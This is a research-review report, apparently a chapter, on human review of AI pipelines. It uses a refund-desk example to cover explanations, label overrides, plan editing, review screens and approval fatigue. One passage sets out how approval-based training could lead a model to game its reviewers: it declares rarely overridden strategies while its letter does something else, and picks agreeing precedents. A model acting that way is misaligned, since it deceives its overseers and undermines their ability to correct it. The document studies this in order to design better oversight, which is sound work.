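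Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared the two styles with 274 participants, who had to identify birds in 12 photographs. Participants had reference pictures of each species, answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion, then answered again. The AI was right on seven of the 12. Depending on the group, people saw no explanation, a picture with the important areas highlighted, the two most similar pictures from the AI's training data, or those two pictures with highlighting:

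| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Examples with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

The two groups that saw examples were better at adopting correct advice (higher RAIR) than the group that saw only highlighted features. But they also gave up more of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong (lower RSR) than the group without explanations. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and none of the explanations improved final accuracy over the AI's suggestion alone.

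Examples helped people understand what the AI was doing, but that understanding didn't make them better at judging whether it was right. In a second part of the experiment, participants guessed the AI's suggestion from the explanation. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, they guessed correctly much more often from examples than from highlighting.

The way Casolin and colleagues chose the examples may explain part of this. They used the AI's internal representation of each photograph to select the most similar training pictures. If the AI had mistaken one species for another, the examples would often show the wrong species too. The resemblance might convince a participant, even though it came from the same representation that led to the error.

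Casolin and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people identify wrong advice in an image task. Wang and Yin found that highlighted features helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, while examples did not. Du and colleagues found no difference in how often people accepted recommendations in a clinical setting. Morrison and colleagues found that bird experts were especially likely to be misled when good examples accompanied a wrong suggestion, so expertise may not protect a reviewer.

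Valerie Chen and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions with examples, even though they often said that highlighted features were easier to use. The examples in that study came with their correct answers and the AI's predictions, whereas Casolin and colleagues showed pictures without labels. Participants also had to think aloud, which probably made them study the examples more closely than a refund reviewer with a minute per reply would.

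Precedents at the refund desk also include the recorded decisions, so a reviewer can compare the outcomes as well as the facts. If all three clerks asked for a photograph and the draft offers €12, she can see at a glance that something may be wrong, without having to decide in the abstract which strategy is best.

Agreement between the model's choice and the retrieved examples is harder to interpret. If three clerks wrongly offered partial refunds in near-identical cases, a model that tends to follow recorded decisions, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does, can be led to offer another. The reviewer will then see an offer and three precedents that agree with it. She may count these as four independent opinions in favour, but the model may simply have copied the clerks, and the clerks may share one mistaken habit.

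## Overriding a label: does a correction improve the result?

Suppose a reviewer distrusts that agreement and decides that the kettle customer should send a photograph before the shop pays anything. She can make this change in three ways, which differ in how much else they affect.

The reviewer can edit the reply, replacing the €12 refund with a request for a photograph. The customer gets exactly the letter the reviewer wants, but the recorded strategy is still "offer a partial refund", and the edit changes nothing for the next customer.

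She can replace the label with "ask for evidence" and have the pipeline search and draft again. This takes one click, and the new search may find more useful past cases, such as ones where clerks explained what a photograph should show. But she then has to read a second draft, which may leave out a good sentence from the first.

Or she can change the rule by adding "always ask for a photograph before paying for damage" to the pipeline's instructions. This could prevent the same mistake tomorrow, but it would also apply to complaints she has never seen, including one where the courier has already recorded that the parcel was crushed.

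Editing a five-sentence letter will often be quicker than overriding the label. An override makes more sense when later steps depend heavily on the label, and a new rule makes sense when the same mistake keeps coming back.

Some tools let people limit what a correction changes. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents one for plans that several AI agents carry out together. When a person edits the plan directly, the edit takes effect exactly as made, without a model. When they give written feedback, a model regenerates either the whole plan or only the part they selected. A refund desk could likewise let a reviewer redraft just the paragraph with the offer.

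A new rule needs checking after it has run for a while. At the end of the study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw a list of the actions that had gone through and said whether each was fine, unwanted or unclear. The desk could do the same a week after a rule change, using the replies that the new rule altered.

### What a correction does to accuracy

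Concept bottleneck models, whose answer *f*(*g*(*x*)) depends only on the concepts *g*(*x*), give the simplest case of a correction. A person compares the concepts with the input and replaces some of them, which gives *t*(*g*(*x*), *x*), and the model computes its answer again. If *y* is the right answer, the change in accuracy, as Skirzyński and colleagues define it, is

$$\Delta = P\big(f(t(g(x), x)) = y\big) - P\big(f(g(x)) = y\big)$$

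This is the share of cases that the corrections fix minus the share that they spoil. If a share *q* of the answers start out wrong, and people fix a fraction *r* of those and spoil a fraction *b* of the right ones, then

$$\Delta = qr - (1 - q)b$$

Corrections therefore help only if *q* is greater than *b*/(*r* + *b*). In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people overrode about 39 percent of wrong advice and 28 percent of right advice. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong more than 42 percent of the time for overriding it to do more good than harm, but it was wrong only 25 percent of the time. So as a pipeline improves, its reviewers have to become more selective to avoid making its results worse.

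Even a positive Δ doesn't show that the labels were worth having, because a system without them might do better. In one of the tests by Skirzyński and colleagues, correcting every concept raised a bottleneck model's accuracy from 77.6 to 85.7 percent, but an ordinary neural network without concepts reached 88 percent.

The idea that corrections help goes back largely to the 2020 experiments of Koh and colleagues. Their x-ray model used ten concepts to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Replacing two of its concept values with the true ones cut its typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from an oracle, a program that looked up the true values in the dataset, so nobody had to notice a mistake or risk making one. The researchers called their results on bird photographs optimistic because the experiment assumed that experts never misidentify a concept. They also wrote that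 human studies were needed to show whether a radiologist and the model together could outperform either alone.

Supplying the true concepts didn't always reduce a model's error. When Koh and colleagues trained a model with much more weight on predicting the final grade than on predicting the concepts, supplying the true concepts slightly increased its error.

### When people make the corrections

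*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports what it describes as the first human studies of concept bottleneck models in a shared task. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs showing either melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. The model diagnosed 70 percent of the photographs correctly. In the other, 104 laypeople, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested a move.

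The blackjack concepts included the player's hand total and the dealer's first card. Half of the players and all of the dermatology participants had a slider beside each concept. Moving a slider immediately updated the model's answer.

| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People who could change a concept | 12 | 52 |
| People who changed at least one | 7 | 23 |
| Changes they made | 93 | 243 |
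| Changes classed as correcting an error | 48 | 83 |
| Changes that altered the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

More than half of the people who had sliders in the blackjack study never moved one. The researchers classed many of the changes as adjustments rather than corrections because the person moved the slider only partway or more than once, which suggests that they were exploring how the model worked. A refund desk that counts every override as a model error could overcount the model's errors, since some reviewers will change a label just to see the other draft.

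In the dermatology study, and with the less accurate of two blackjack models, participants' changes generally left the concepts as accurate as before or made them more accurate, but final decisions barely improved. Dermatology participants who changed concepts diagnosed 78.6 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0 percent for those who didn't. Blackjack players who changed concepts showed no statistically significant improvement in how often they chose the best move, compared with players without sliders. Participants chose whether to use the sliders, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a correction. The dermatology comparison, with 12 participants, was also too small to detect a modest effect.

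Just seeing the concepts seemed to help the blackjack players. With the accurate model, which was right 98.9 percent of the time, players who saw only its suggestion chose the best move 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 91.0 percent for players who also saw the concepts. With the less accurate model (81.3 percent), the figures were 78.1 and 81.4 percent. The combined difference was significant (*p* = 0.042), but the test was one-sided and each group had about 13 people, so the evidence is weak. Adding sliders brought no consistent gain, and with the accurate model, every group that had them scored below 87 percent.

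A blackjack player can check "your hand totals 16" by looking at the cards, which may be why the display was useful without any corrections. If she notices that the model has misread an ace, she can ignore its suggestion and choose her own move. Similarly, the refund reviewer can benefit from spotting a bad label without overriding it, as long as she can edit the letter.

Furby and colleagues argue that corrections also helped the dermatology participants trust the model to the right degree. On photographs where people changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6 percent of the time, close to its 70 percent accuracy. On the other photographs, they agreed 81.8 percent of the time. But people were probably more likely to change a concept when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. And even if they agree with the model about as often as it is right, they may be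 agreeing on photographs it got wrong.

Corrections have worked better where the person knows something the model can't. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mysore and colleagues of a system that recommended documents based on an editable profile of each user's interests. When users edited their profiles, recommendation accuracy rose by 20 to 47 percent. People are the best authority on their own interests, whereas a dermatologist and a model both work from the same photograph. An override at the refund desk is therefore most likely to help when the reviewer has information that isn't in the complaint, such as knowing that the warehouse sent out a batch of cracked lids last week.

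### Why a right correction can leave the answer wrong

Only 14 of the 93 changes in the dermatology study altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect the model gave weight to different concepts than the doctors did. A doctor may therefore correct the sign she considers most important with little effect on the model's output.

The list may also lack the concept needed to decide a case. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with their two types of cartoon robot. In one version, the list of concepts named six specific foot shapes, but 40 percent of the test robots had other shapes. With every listed concept correct, the model classified 92 percent of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77 percent of those with unfamiliar feet. When the list instead had one broad concept, pointy or flat feet, the figures were 93 and 91 percent. A refund desk could have the same problem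 if its list included "ask for a photograph" and "ask for a receipt" but had no label for requesting a video of a rattling motor. The broader label "ask for evidence" would cover all three requests.

Sometimes the result is wrong even though the concepts are right, because the error is in the step after them. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this error from a wrong concept because it needs a different repair. The final step may have learned a misleading pattern, which correcting concepts won't remove. In the refund pipeline, "offer a partial refund" could be the right label while the drafting step always offers 30 percent of the price, regardless of the damage. The reviewer then has to edit the amount, and an engineer has to fix the drafting step.

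*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that leakage can raise a standard model's error when several concepts are corrected at once, even if the corrections are right.

Engineers can also weaken corrections without noticing. The robot model could not recognise knees, although knees helped to determine a robot's type. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the model ignore knees, it became more accurate without corrections, so the change would have looked like an improvement in an ordinary test. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 before, because the model no longer used the concept that most needed a person's help. A team that tunes a refund pipeline to be more accurate without reviewers should therefore test whether overrides still work.

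### Editing an agent's plan

An AI agent's plan is closer to a strategy label than a concept score is, because the plan is text that later steps are supposed to follow. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can edit such plans. In a simulation, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card, with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. They were split into four groups, which differed in whether people could edit the plan and whether the agent carried it out alone or let them approve and correct each action.

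The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was perfect and three for which it had flaws. They graded every plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct. Where the two groups that could edit had different average plan scores, the table gives both:

| Task | Agent's plan | Plan after editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: editing only | Correct: supervising only | Correct: both |
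|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| **Average** | **3.8** | **3.6 / 3.7** | **54%** | **47%** | **53%** | **56%** |

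Editing clearly improved only the currency plan. That plan had put two transactions into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. Splitting the step fixed the problem, but few people managed it.

All three perfect plans got worse, as did the flawed plan for the TV repair. A perfect plan can't improve, so any change to its substance risks making it worse. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, and some deletions may have removed details the agent needed. Editing alone gained 10 points on the currency task and lost 20 on the alarms. If every task were like one of those two, the gains would offset the losses only if two thirds of the plans were flawed.

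The trip example shows that a correction has to reach the step that contains the error. The plan was perfect, so editing it couldn't have helped, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who supervised the execution could catch this, and their success rate was about 22 percent instead of 5 percent. Similarly, if the refund pipeline picks the right strategy but retrieves the wrong past cases, the reviewer needs to be able to replace the cases.

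Taking part in the planning didn't make people better judges of the plans. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted "yes" as justified for a perfect plan and "no" for a flawed one. About half of the answers were justified in every group. For the three flawed plans, at most 27 percent of people in any group answered "no". Editing also increased mental demand and frustration.

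GPT-3.5-turbo is now very old. Newer models write better plans, so people have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. Newer models may also produce better results after a poor edit. The closest later experiments use newer models but different tasks.

In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 35 people direct a two-armed robot in jobs such as clearing a table, using plans from GPT-5.1. Each person tried three versions of the interface. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one showed every step and allowed edits. All three let people watch a simulation and rewrite their instructions. When people could edit the plan, they felt more in control and found the robot easier to understand than when they couldn't see it. They also revised their plans almost twice as often, an average of 6.9 times instead of 3.7. Their success at the task didn't differ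 significantly. The work felt harder when they could edit the plan than when they could only see it, but this difference was significant only for the easiest task.

The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, it compared the plan with a strong alternative, because people without the plan could already see what the robot would do and ask for something else. The refund reviewer is in the same position when she has only the draft and can ask for a new one. Six participants also complained that similar instructions produced different plans. A reviewer could have the same problem if she overrides one label and the tone and the amount change too.

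Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a spreadsheet planning feature with 24 people, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only ten people changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, yet 14 spoke favourably about being able to edit it. The finished spreadsheets differed little from those the same people made without planning, although tasks such as drawing up a household budget have no right answer to score against.

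The agent's questions may have been the most useful part of that feature. Before it wrote a plan, the agent asked about anything unclear, and people answered 88 of its 99 questions. With planning, 14 percent of their requirements came up only after the agent had changed the spreadsheet, compared with 41 percent without it. A refund pipeline could also ask the reviewer a question before drafting, for example when it is unclear whether the desk pays without a photograph. Reviewers would probably find it easier to answer that question than to notice that a label stated with confidence is wrong.

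Approval rates are weak evidence of whether people review plans carefully. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a deployment in which software engineers approved 82 percent of the coding plans an AI system generated. The plans may have been good, or the engineers may have skimmed them. The paper also reviews interviews with experienced developers. To review less code, they sometimes treated an agent's plan as a stand-in for its work and assumed the agent had followed it.

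### Which labels to check first

A refund desk with 2,000 complaints a day and two reviewers can't check every label. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing which concepts to correct, again using true values from the dataset as the corrections. On bird photographs, halving the model's error took 43 corrections in random order, but 12 when the researchers started with the concepts with the least certain predictions.

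Uncertainty alone can waste a reviewer's time on labels that make no difference. Another method that Shin and colleagues tested also considers how far a correction would move the answer. If the model gives concept *i* a probability *p* of being present, the concept's score is

$$s_i = (1 - p)\,D_0 + p\,D_1$$

where *D*₀ is how much the answer would change if a person marked the concept as absent, and *D*₁ is the change if she marked it as present. This method did best on skin images, though its advantage over random order was smaller there.

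The refund desk could measure the change in euros. Suppose the pipeline gives "offer a partial refund" a 60 percent chance of being right for the kettle and "ask for evidence" 40 percent. Switching would change the immediate payment by €12, so the score is 0.4 × 12, or 4.8. For a scratched pan, the pipeline is split evenly between a partial refund and a voucher. Both are worth €12, so switching would not change the amount and the score is zero. The reviewer should look at the kettle, even though the pan's label is more uncertain.

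Neither method finds incorrect labels that the model predicted with high confidence. The desk should therefore also check some labels at random to see whether its way of choosing works. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* similarly includes a random order to remove any advantage from choosing which concept to ask about.

Reviewers who make mistakes have another reason not to check everything. Skirzyński and colleagues corrected a robot model's concepts using the true values, a simulated expert who was right 80 percent of the time on each concept, or a language model. They always started with the concepts most likely to change the answer.

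| Source of corrections | None | Up to one concept | Up to three | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

One correction produced nearly all of the possible gain. Further corrections by the simulated expert did more harm than good, probably because the model had already got most of the remaining concepts right and the expert replaced some of them with errors.

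The language model was also right about 80 percent of the time, but its errors were concentrated on knees, where people's help mattered most. When the researchers swapped its answers about knees with the expert's, the benefits swapped too. A reviewer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the value of her overrides. A reviewer who is excellent at spotting late claims but no better than chance at spotting dishonest ones shouldn't override labels on suspected fraud.

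Checking more can also cost more than it saves. In a second test, Skirzyński and colleagues had models decide whether completed Sudoku boards were valid and pass uncertain boards to a person, who could verify some of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. They measured the work saved as

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards the model decides} - \text{average share of concepts a person checks}$$

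For one type of model, the figure rose from 53 percent without checks to 67 percent with up to three checks per uncertain board, then fell to 58 percent when a person checked all 27. The estimates are imprecise, and other types of model behaved differently, but these results show why the desk should count the reviewer's effort as well as the errors she fixes.

Designers can make part of this choice before any reviewer sees the screen by showing only labels that affect the decision. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this with programs that learn simple games. After simulated corrections, programs with labels chosen this way scored 87 percent better than the alternatives in one game, but only 0.5 percent better in another.

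### What happens to a correction afterwards

An ordinary override affects one reply, so the reviewer may have to make the same correction again. To avoid this, Steinmann and colleagues gave a concept bottleneck model a memory that stores each mistake with its correction. If a new case is similar enough to a stored one, the model applies the old correction automatically.

On altered bird photographs, the memory raised accuracy from 64.8 to 69.1 percent. Nearly all the gain came from a small group of cases that the memory matched to earlier mistakes, where accuracy rose from 5.0 to 88.7 percent. Fine-tuning the model takes more computation but reached a higher overall accuracy of 74.7 percent. The stored corrections were all true values from the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a memory contains a reviewer's mistakes.

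The designer has to decide how similar two cases must be for a correction to be reused. If the threshold is too strict, the memory rarely helps, but if it is too loose, the kettle override could make the pipeline ask for a photograph the customer has already sent. Steinmann and colleagues look for the loosest threshold at which reused corrections don't lower accuracy. A refund desk could test its own threshold on old complaints, and show the reviewer a note such as "label changed because of your correction on 3 March" so that she can undo the change.

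The desk could also save the corrected reply as a precedent that the search step could retrieve. If the model follows precedents, it could then repeat one hasty override in its replies to every similar complaint.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) notes that some pipelines also fine-tune models on human corrections, treating each one as another demonstration. This assumes the corrections are right. If clerks split 60 to 40 over how to label borderline complaints, the model will partly learn the preferences of whichever reviewer overrides most often.

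Training on approvals carries a greater risk, because a model can win approval without being right. Suppose a share *p* of replies are right, and reviewers approve a fraction *a* of the right ones and *w* of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then

$$A = pa + (1 - p)w$$

Suppose 80 percent of replies are right, and reviewers approve 95 percent of the right replies and 50 percent of the wrong ones. They would then approve 86 percent of all replies. Raising the share of right replies to 90 percent would raise approvals to 90.5 percent. But if wrong replies became convincing enough that reviewers approved 80 percent of them, approvals would rise to 92 percent without any more replies being right. Training that rewards approval would therefore favour the second change.

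Labels and past cases give the model more ways to do this. It could learn to declare whichever strategy reviewers seldom override, then write a letter that does something else. If it also chooses which past cases to display, it could learn to pick the ones that agree with its draft. This could happen without anyone intending it, and without the model having any notion of deception. In the used-car experiment, showing two extra assessments led people to accept more wrong advice, an effect that such training could exploit.

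The desk can reduce this risk by training the model on verdicts from experienced clerks instead. The clerks could judge a random sample of replies, including ones that reviewers approved, using the full file but without seeing the label, the past cases the model chose or the reviewer's decision. They would judge far fewer replies than the reviewers do and would still make some mistakes, but the model couldn't improve its score by choosing a more reassuring label.

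## Designing the review screen and the record

Those clerks need the full file, but a reviewer with about a minute per reply has no time to read it. The refund desk therefore has to design a screen for the reviewer and a separate record for an auditor, who may ask six months later why the kettle customer got €12.

### Deciding before seeing the label

A suggested label can sway people even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories, with a suggested category on the screen. The suggestions, which supposedly came from a new AI product, were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent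 among very experienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists making their final estimates gave only slightly more weight to their own earlier assessment than to the AI's, and the AI appeared to influence them more under time pressure.

The reviewer could choose a strategy before the label appears. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to prevent anchoring and to keep a record of what the reviewer thought, but trials haven't shown that it improves the final decision.

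Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to see an AI's opinion on diagnostic cases either before or after forming their own. The AI-first group scored 85 percent and the AI-second group 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 points. Judging by the transcripts, when physicians went first, their answers also seemed to influence the AI's analysis, although it was instructed to analyse the case on its own. If the refund desk asks reviewers to choose first, it should keep their choice from the model until the pipeline has recorded its own label.

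In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a version that saves time by showing advice only after a disagreement. Eighty-six people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition, they saw the AI's answer immediately. In another, they first answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

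With the second arrangement, people rejected right advice in 4.0 percent of cases instead of 5.6, and accepted wrong advice in 0.9 percent instead of 2.1. But in another 1.9 percent of cases the person and the AI made the same mistake, so nothing prompted a second look. Overall accuracy was 93.2 percent, compared with about 92.3 when people saw the advice immediately, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If the reviewer and the pipeline both miss the rule about photographs, a screen that reacts only to disagreement won't help.

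Letting people ask for advice didn't improve accuracy either. In another of the face-matching experiments, participants requested the AI's answer in 26.5 percent of trials. They followed the answer more when they had asked for it, but they made more mistakes on trials where they didn't ask and the AI would have been right.

A first choice can also be hard to give up. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after the analysis controlled for whether their answer or the AI's was right. A reviewer who decides first may therefore hold on to her bad judgments as well as her good ones.

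The refund desk could reasonably compromise by asking reviewers for a first choice on a random tenth of the complaints. If each choice takes ten seconds, a reviewer would spend 33 minutes a day choosing for all 200 replies, but only about three minutes for a tenth of them. The sample would also give the desk the first choices it needs to compute RAIR and RSR.

### How much of the process to show

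*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once and could read a trace, a running account of the agent's steps with screenshots. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many mainly checked the final result.

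The researchers then tried three shorter summaries. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct:

| Summary | What it showed | Right judgments when the answer was wrong | Right judgments when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
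| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable, which points to a real problem with showing steps. A refund reviewer who sees a sensible strategy and three similar cases could likewise approve a draft that offers the wrong amount.

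For the last study, the researchers showed the requirements and assumptions on the same screen as the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with the original trace. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper:

| | Original trace | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
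| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new screen didn't help reviewers catch more errors. Reviewers who missed an error were more confident than before, which is consistent with the screen reassuring them, but the confidence interval for this increase only just excludes no effect. Reviewers may have caught errors faster, but the interval for that gain includes no effect.

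The researchers wrote the requirements by hand and put a green tick beside each one the trace listed as met, including any the agent hadn't met. They suspect these ticks raised confidence. The refund screen should therefore show a tick beside "within 30 days" only if a program has compared the dates, even if the drafting model's output lists the claim as in time.

### Showing the rejected strategies

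Participants liked the list of assumptions partly because it reminded them of other choices the agent could have made. The refund screen can do this in one line by showing "ask for evidence" and "decline and explain" next to the selected strategy. The reviewer then doesn't have to remember the alternatives and can override the agent by clicking the strategy she prefers.

None of Microsoft's studies tested the effect of alternatives separately. The best evidence for them is indirect, from the law-test experiment, where explanations that covered every answer option helped students correct the AI's mistakes. The desk could start by showing only the strategies' names and add a short reason for and against each one only for complaints where experienced clerks often disagree.

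Designers should be careful about showing percentages beside the alternatives. "Partial refund 60, ask for evidence 40" looks like a measurement, but the reviewer can't tell whether 60 means a close call unless someone has compared such numbers with clerks' decisions.

### Activity and effective oversight

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when the screen gives no sign of an error. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that broke a requirement but didn't make the checks fail. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

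They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent), although they had usually done some checking:

| What participants did in the 71 tasks with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
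| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted check. In one task, the code had to total a member's charges but silently ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The participants usually couldn't tell when their checking had failed. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Time was a better sign. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62 against 43 percent), perhaps reading or thinking, which a count of clicks would not record.

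A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface could show which requirements the automatic checks leave untested, though they didn't try it. On the refund screen, "Checked: delivery date, price paid. Not checked: whether the damage justifies the amount" would be more useful than a green "policy check passed" because it shows the reviewer where to look.

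### Opening the evidence and showing the consequences

A link to the refund policy should open at the relevant clause, with the clause highlighted and a few sentences visible on either side, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole policy. Links to past cases should open the same way, at the clerk's decision and the facts behind it.

To make this possible, the pipeline has to save the location of each piece of evidence when it uses it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this for coding agents. It breaks an agent's work into small units, keeps each unit's original text and location, and groups the units by activity. The researchers asked eight language models, acting as monitors, to find decisions that a user should verify and point to the evidence. The method improved most of the monitors' scores, but the researchers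 did not test it with human reviewers.

Highlights also draw attention away from everything else. One of Microsoft's participants complained that citations make people follow the agent's path and keep them from checking it against other sources. In the kettle complaint, highlighting "cracked lid" helps unless the customer writes in the next sentence that they dropped it. The reviewer should always be able to open the full complaint with one click.

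The screen should also state what approval will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. "Send €12 now; the shop can't take it back" is more useful to a reviewer than "run refund step".

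For the rest of the layout, hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends showing an email as an email, hiding minor details in collapsible sections, and adding keyboard shortcuts. This advice comes from experience building such tools, not from an experiment.

### What an override should cost

In Microsoft's initial study, some participants wanted to suggest a different action when the agent asked for approval, instead of just accepting or rejecting the one it proposed. They also wanted to go back to the step with the error, change it and continue from there. A label override lets the refund reviewer do both.

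If approval takes one key but an override requires a typed reason and a 20-second wait for the new draft, a tired reviewer has an incentive to approve even when she has doubts. The override should also take one click, with a choice of reasons such as "breaks policy", "wrong facts" or "my preference". While the new draft loads, she could move to the next complaint. The old draft should remain available in case the new one is worse.

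Overrides can also be too easy. When people could freely edit an agent's plan in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, they made every one of the perfect plans worse on average. Having to choose a reason for an override slows the reviewer slightly and makes her decide whether she is correcting an error or expressing a preference. None of these studies varied how much effort an override takes, so the desk would have to find the right amount by trial.

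### Which cases should interrupt the reviewer

Someone who has to approve hundreds of actions may stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure is little evidence of fatigue by itself, because a careful person would also approve 97 percent of the commands if that many were safe.

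Anthropic also ran a test with a known right answer. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused only six of the commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

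The company published these results to justify replacing most of its prompts with the automated check. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code, but low stakes alone wouldn't explain why they caught fewer commands as a session went on.

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. Some of those rejections may be changes of mind, but users clearly don't approve everything by reflex. A strategy label resembles a plan in content, but if reviewers see one 200 times a day, they may come to treat it like a permission request.

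In 80 of the 290 file incidents, users had avoided the prompts altogether by setting the agent to run without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cautions that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. So 1,000 approvals in a row wouldn't show that a refund desk can safely remove the reviewer.

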